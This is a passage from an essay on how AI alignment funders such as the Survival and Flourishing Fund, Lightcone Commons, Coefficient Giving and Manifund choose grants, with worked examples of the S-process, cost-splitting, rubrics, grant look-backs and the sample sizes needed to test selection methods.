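The most serious objection is that the judges may be wrong. A market that predicted them perfectly would extend their mistakes to every proposal, and its forecasts would still score well. A funder could reduce this risk by appointing judges from rival schools of thought, running a separate market for each school and funding the favourites of both. It could also test the judges first by having them rate old proposals whose results are now known, with names and dates removed. This would take weeks instead of years. However, the test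 would work only if the judges didn't recognise the projects, and in a field this small they often would.

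## How alignment funders choose today

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) already distributes money based on the opinions of a few trusted judges, without a prediction market. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its judges recommenders. A round goes roughly like this:

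1. Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. It starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless.
2. The recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss, compare notes and revise their curves.
3. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which settle how much money each one controls.
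4. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn it assigns a small sum, such as $1,000, to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
5. The donor makes any final adjustments and pays.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each control $100,000 and assign $50,000 per turn. The table shows how much each values an applicant's first and second $50,000.

| Applicant | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
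|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability lab | 7 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Fellowship | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Ana gives her first $50,000 to the theory group, and Ben gives his to the lab. Ana would have given her second $50,000 to the lab, but Ben has already funded the part she values at 7, so she gives the theory group another $50,000. Ben then gives his second $50,000 to the fellowship. The theory group ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each. A committee that averaged the two sets of values would have given the lab and the fellowship $100,000 each and the theory group nothing.

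SFF intends this result. It says the S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that everyone likes. That suits a field with rival schools, since a school needs only one recommender to get its best work funded. But the most enthusiastic recommender is often the most mistaken. If twelve recommenders misjudge a project by independent, normally distributed amounts, the most favourable estimate will on average be 1.6 standard deviations too high.

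The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how often only one group of recommenders funded a project. Twelve recommenders were split into a main track of six, a track of three for projects on freedom, and a track of three for projects on fairness. All twelve could fund any applicant. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 drew money from only one track and nine drew money from all three. Two recommenders publicly disowned a grant to Ovelle Bio, a company that was still due to receive $667,000. SFF also simulated an extra recommender with everyone's average opinion, which directed about a tenth of the money.

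These figures overstate the disagreement. The tracks had different aims, and once one track has funded a project, the others have less reason to fund it. MIRI received $1,561,000 from the freedom track and $46,000 from the main one, but two of the six main-track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run MIRI, and recommenders are not allowed to fund an organisation if they have a conflict of interest.

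The curves also reward applicants for asking for more. Suppose a curve falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use, and the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant who could use $200,000 then receives $100,000, while one who persuades the recommenders that it could use $400,000 receives $200,000. Recommenders can change the curve's shape to correct for this, but only if they notice it.

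SFF told recommenders in its 2026 round to expect about 30 hours of work, which is about nine minutes for each of some 200 applications. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that they had read no application in full and that some colleagues had submitted curves that did not express their real views. SFF's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had divided up the closer investigations. The recommender still thought the grants probably achieved over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

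### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had helped build SFF's software, opened the S-process to other donors. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he expected a first round of about $20 million, with recommendations around 23 October and further rounds every three months. The judges, called evaluators, included Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom alignment researchers had suggested as judges for a prediction market.

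Evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, which should ease the demands on their time. Applicants answer four short sets of questions. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both.

When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose one is giving away $3 million and would pay up to $100,000 for a project, while the other is giving away $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in a ratio of three to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000. If the first donor hid their interest, the second would pay the full $150,000.

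Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in four SFF rounds and an evaluator for the new platform, conceded in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the system to some extent, but thought others would notice. Others probably would notice if an evaluator praised a project in writing and then left it off their list, but a donor who had said nothing about the project would be harder to catch.

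Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, so one who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This rewards them for winning donors' trust, whether or not the grants succeed. Their judgments may also be less independent than they look, because the platform's staff attach a one-to-five-star rating to each application before the evaluators read it.

### Grantees the funder has recruited

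Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. Hazell calls this active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker decides what the field lacks, outlines a project and persuades someone to start it. Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also has a committee that makes grants without applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

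Manifund applicants post their projects on its website, and regrantors, who each control a budget, decide individually and in public which to fund. Some projects get their money within days. Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, compared with nearly $1.8 million for Coefficient's. Public decisions leave a record that outsiders can check, but regrantors may be less frank than the advisers whose names MATS kept secret.

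A funder that recruits a grantee cannot hide the name from itself, because it chose the person before the proposal existed. It could show the plan to an outside reader without the name, but much of the case for the grant is that this particular person agreed to do the work. A lottery needs several acceptable candidates, and here there is only one. If the funder approached three people and then drew lots, the two who lost might already have made plans to leave their jobs.

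Funders could still use a lottery at an earlier stage, when choosing which ideas to pursue. Hazell says Coefficient had a steady supply of promising ideas that nobody had time to explore. If its staff listed 40 such ideas and could pursue only 20, they could choose the 20 by lottery. Two years later, they could see how much their recruiting had achieved by checking how many of the other 20 projects had started anyway.

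A funder can build blinded review and lotteries into an open call from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs an open call named the Alignment Project, with £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewers could have chosen the shortlist without seeing applicants' names, and AISI could have drawn lots among shortlisted proposals that its reviewers could not rank.

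### The dispute over formal criteria

In 2025 the head of an AI policy group accused the five largest institutional funders of AI safety of judging grants informally and subjectively. The critic had spent five years refereeing competitions for homelessness grants in the western United States, where judges scored applications against a written rubric. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance.

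The critic argued in part that AI governance funders get too little feedback to correct their mistakes through experience alone, whereas a malaria charity can see whether infections fall and adjust its methods. Without written criteria, neither outsiders nor the grantmakers can tell whether the grantmakers are giving too much weight to something irrelevant, such as whether an applicant thinks as they do. The critic also complained of never learning what results donors had expected from the policy group, and said the group might have changed its work or refused the money if it had known.

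Under the proposed remedy, funders would publish their goals, give each a weight and add up the points, but grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

Hazell's account of the job, from the following March, is a partial answer. Besides accepting or rejecting proposals, grantmakers suggest a different budget, a longer grant, an extra hire or a more ambitious plan, and they may make the second half of the money depend on milestones. A score given to a proposal on arrival would therefore describe a plan that the grantmaker was about to change. Hazell also spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees and introducing people to one another.

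That is a good reason not to rank first drafts by points, but a funder should still record why it funded the final version. At an hour per grant, recording this for all its AI safety grants in 2025 would have taken Coefficient 226 hours. Hazell also says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. The secrecy may be justified, but it means outsiders can't check the claim that informal judgment works.

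The critic's evidence came from policy work, and a rubric would be harder to write for alignment research. Apartments are easy to count, but a rubric that gave points for conference papers would favour interpretability over control, regardless of which was more important. SFF's curves already express a recommender's judgment in numbers, but they do not show which factors went into it. Agreed weights could reduce the disagreements in TASTE where researchers valued different things, but not those where they expected different outcomes.

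### Judging projects apart from people

Some of the difficulty comes from combining three tasks in one application. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, lists them as working out what the field needs, designing a project to meet that need, and finding someone to run it. Applicants currently must do the first two and then nominate themselves for the third. Active grantmaking moves much of this work to the funder's staff, who are short of time and can approach only people they know.

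Kim proposes that specialists find the gaps and publish detailed plans, then invite people to apply to carry them out. Her main example is the Launch Sequence, an open call from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Anyone may propose a project to prepare the world for advanced AI, even if they don't want to run it. The institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea. It helps proposers turn their proposals into plans, introduces them to donors and looks for someone to lead each project. Another organisation, Atlas Computing, wants to employ people full-time to find and define neglected problems.

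Funders could draw on a much larger pool if they let one person identify a gap and another run the project. If one person in ten can spot an important gap, one in ten can run a project, and the two abilities are unrelated, then only ten people in a field of 1,000 can do both, while 100 can do each job. The real gain would be smaller, because people who are good at one are probably more likely to be good at the other.

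The split would also allow methods that recruitment rules out. Reviewers could judge a plan without seeing its author's name, since someone else could carry it out. The funder could consider the team afterwards, as Hubble's panels do. If several qualified people applied to run the same plan, the funder could choose among them by lottery.

Kim thinks judging whether someone can carry out a fixed plan is much easier than judging a new idea and an unknown person together. It may be easier, but MATS has had limited success in predicting how its fellows will perform, which suggests it is still not easy.

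Kim's method is a poor fit for theoretical research. Someone with an idea for a proof often cannot write it as a plan that a stranger could follow, and the plan may change as soon as the first step fails. The method would work much better for a detection benchmark, a shared dataset or a replication of an earlier result, because the author can specify in advance what the finished product must do.

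### Look-backs at alignment grants

Few people have checked what alignment grants achieved. In 2021 the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere published a review of grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. The fund gives mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. Sempere looked for public information about each grantee and set aside five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 as follows.

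| Verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) had met or exceeded expectations. With so few grants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. He could not judge another six, which had received over a third of the money. The rate for all 23 would be 48% if those six had all failed and 74% if they had all succeeded. One person made all these judgments, and expectations reconstructed years later tend to drift towards what actually happened.

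Funders' own accounts mostly describe their best grants. Hazell quotes Berger on Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS, which was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project run by some students. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. This shows that a small speculative grant can do very well. Readers would need the results of all the other small speculative grants Coefficient made at the time to learn how often they do well.

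The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) records allow a faster but weaker check. According to SFF, applicants normally need a speculation grant, a quick award that one trusted person can approve, to be sure of a place in a round. Recommenders judge the same applicants a few months later. In 2025, the applicants on SFF's list of 88 recommendations had already been promised $7.67 million in speculation grants, and the recommenders supported all but $590,000 of that. The list leaves out roughly 30 applicants who received no recommendation, so the real rate of agreement was lower. The check also compares one set of opinions with another, before most of the work is finished.

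### How large a trial would need to be

A look-back at one funder's grants cannot show whether another way of choosing would have done better. For that, a funder would have to assign grants at random to two selection methods and compare the results. If the old method succeeds with probability *p*₁ and the new one with probability *p*₂, the number of grants needed in each arm of the trial is about

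*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise in success from 50% to 60%, this comes to

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385.

The last column of the table compares the total for both arms with the 226 AI safety grants that Coefficient listed in 2025.

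| Success rate rises from 50% to | Grants in each arm | Years of Coefficient's grants |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,562 | 13.8 |
| 60% | 385 | 3.4 |
| 65% | 167 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 91 | 0.8 |

Halving the improvement that a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of grants it needs. The funder would also have to wait for the last projects to finish and include every grant in the trial, even those to applicants it had recruited.

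If Coefficient split one year's grants between two methods, with 113 in each arm, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. A positive result would also exaggerate the improvement, because with so few grants only a measured gap of about 13 points or more would be statistically significant.

A different design needs far fewer grants. The funder runs both methods on the same applications and funds every proposal that either one chooses. Suppose each method picks 107 proposals and 75 appear on both lists. Any difference between the methods must then come from the 32 proposals that each chose alone. A ten-point advantage across all 107 becomes a gap of about 33 points among those 32, say 67% against 33%, which is large enough to detect 80% of the time. The trial would need 139 grants instead of 770.

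The saving depends on how much the lists overlap. If they shared only half their proposals, as two NeurIPS committees would, the trial would need about 285 grants. The funder must also be willing to fund proposals that its usual method would reject, and whoever judges the results should not know which method chose each project.

Trials of speed and consistency can be even smaller. SFF makes its decisions about five months after its deadline. If waiting times at a funder average five months with a standard deviation of two months, 63 applications in each arm would be enough to detect a one-month reduction.

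A funder could also test the dispute over rubrics fairly cheaply, because the test requires no extra grants. It could give half its reviewers a rubric and ask all of them to compare pairs of old proposals. If agreement without the rubric is 53%, as in TASTE before discussion, about 125 independent comparisons in each group would probably detect a rise to 70%. If agreement did not rise, the funder would have good reason to doubt that the rubric made its decisions more consistent. Even if agreement rose, the funder would need later results to know whether its decisions were better.
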